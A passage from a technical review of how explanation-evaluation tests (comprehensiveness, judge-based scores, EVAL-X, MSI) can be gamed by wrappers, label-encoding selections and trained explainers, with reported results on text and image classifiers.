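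With the wrapper, comprehensiveness for attention explanations on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions and highlights for full reviews stayed the same. Randomly highlighted words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for LIME, the best of the real methods without it. Sufficiency rose much less because it was already close to its maximum.

Even if its developer is honest, a network trained to score well on the two measures could learn to behave like this wrapper, because incomplete texts are easy to recognise and ordinary training doesn't determine how a network should respond to them. The wrapper doesn't affect tests that use a newly trained network or a separate judge, since they never run the original model on incomplete inputs.

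Hsia and colleagues also found ways to score well with a judge. One was to highlight the words most typical of reviews with the classifier's predicted label, using nothing else about how the classifier works. The judge was right 83.7% of the time with ten words per review and 92.4% with 100 words, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews.

These words are evidence of a kind, since "terrible" does suggest a negative review. But the method leaves out the evidence for the other label, much as class-specific scores do. An explanation can therefore get a good result from the judge even if it has no connection to the classifier's reasoning.

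Their other method is to search each review for a single word that makes the judge output the desired label. Someone without access to the judge can train substitutes for the search. Hsia and colleagues trained four networks in the same way as the judge and used their votes to choose the words. Given only the chosen word, the real judge predicted the right label in 84% of cases.

This is consistent with the proof that EVAL-X weakly detects encoding, because the proof concerns log-probabilities from a perfect judge, and Hsia and colleagues measured the accuracy of a trained one. Accuracy ignores how confident the judge is. In the three-bit example, the judge is right 90% of the time whether it sees the deciding bit alone or together with c, so the two selections have the same accuracy even though their log-probabilities differ (−0.44 and −0.33). In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several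 encoding selections likewise tied with the best non-encoding one on accuracy and AUROC. Log-probabilities are therefore the better choice, but a selector can still exploit a judge's mistakes when they are used.

Training on the test can also be the stated plan. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, propose a new hiding test for images and an explainer trained on an approximation of it. The test, called MSI, chooses a cut-off that divides each image into important and unimportant pixels. It then computes

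MSI = ½ [ (accuracy on important pixels − accuracy on the rest) + (average accuracy while revealing − average accuracy while deleting) ] − share of the image marked important

The last term is meant to correct a weakness of older hiding tests, which can give a tight highlight nearly the same score as one that covers far more than necessary. The explainer is a small network attached to a frozen classifier. It produces a map of values between 0 and 1, multiplies the image by the map and runs the classifier again. Training rewards correct predictions from the masked image and penalises maps that spread over a large area.

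The explainer had the best MSI on all three image collections. The table compares it with Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient-based method, on CIFAR-10.

| CIFAR-10 | Trained explainer | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy while revealing top pixels, higher is better | 0.739 | 0.637 |
| Accuracy while deleting top pixels, lower is better | 0.581 | 0.384 |
| MSI before the size penalty | 0.345 | 0.374 |
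| Size penalty | 0.337 | 0.599 |
| MSI | 0.007 | −0.225 |

Grad-CAM was slightly ahead before the size penalty, so the explainer's advantage on MSI comes entirely from marking a smaller area, which its training rewarded. Grad-CAM does much better on the deletion test, which the explainer's training didn't target. Singh and colleagues think many of these images contain several informative regions, so deleting one still leaves enough information for a correct prediction.

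That may be right, but the classifier never trained on masked images, and the explainer could instead have learned which masks happen to push it towards the correct class. Either explanation would produce a high score for revealing pixels and a weak one for deleting them. Showing the masked images to a judge that had no part in the training could distinguish the two. If the highlighted regions contain real evidence, the judge should recognise the objects too.

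The same caution applies to REAL-X, whose selector may have learned to exploit its own predictor's mistakes on MNIST. Puli and colleagues suggest training a selector directly on STRIPE-X as a next step, but that selector could exploit two estimated quantities instead of one.
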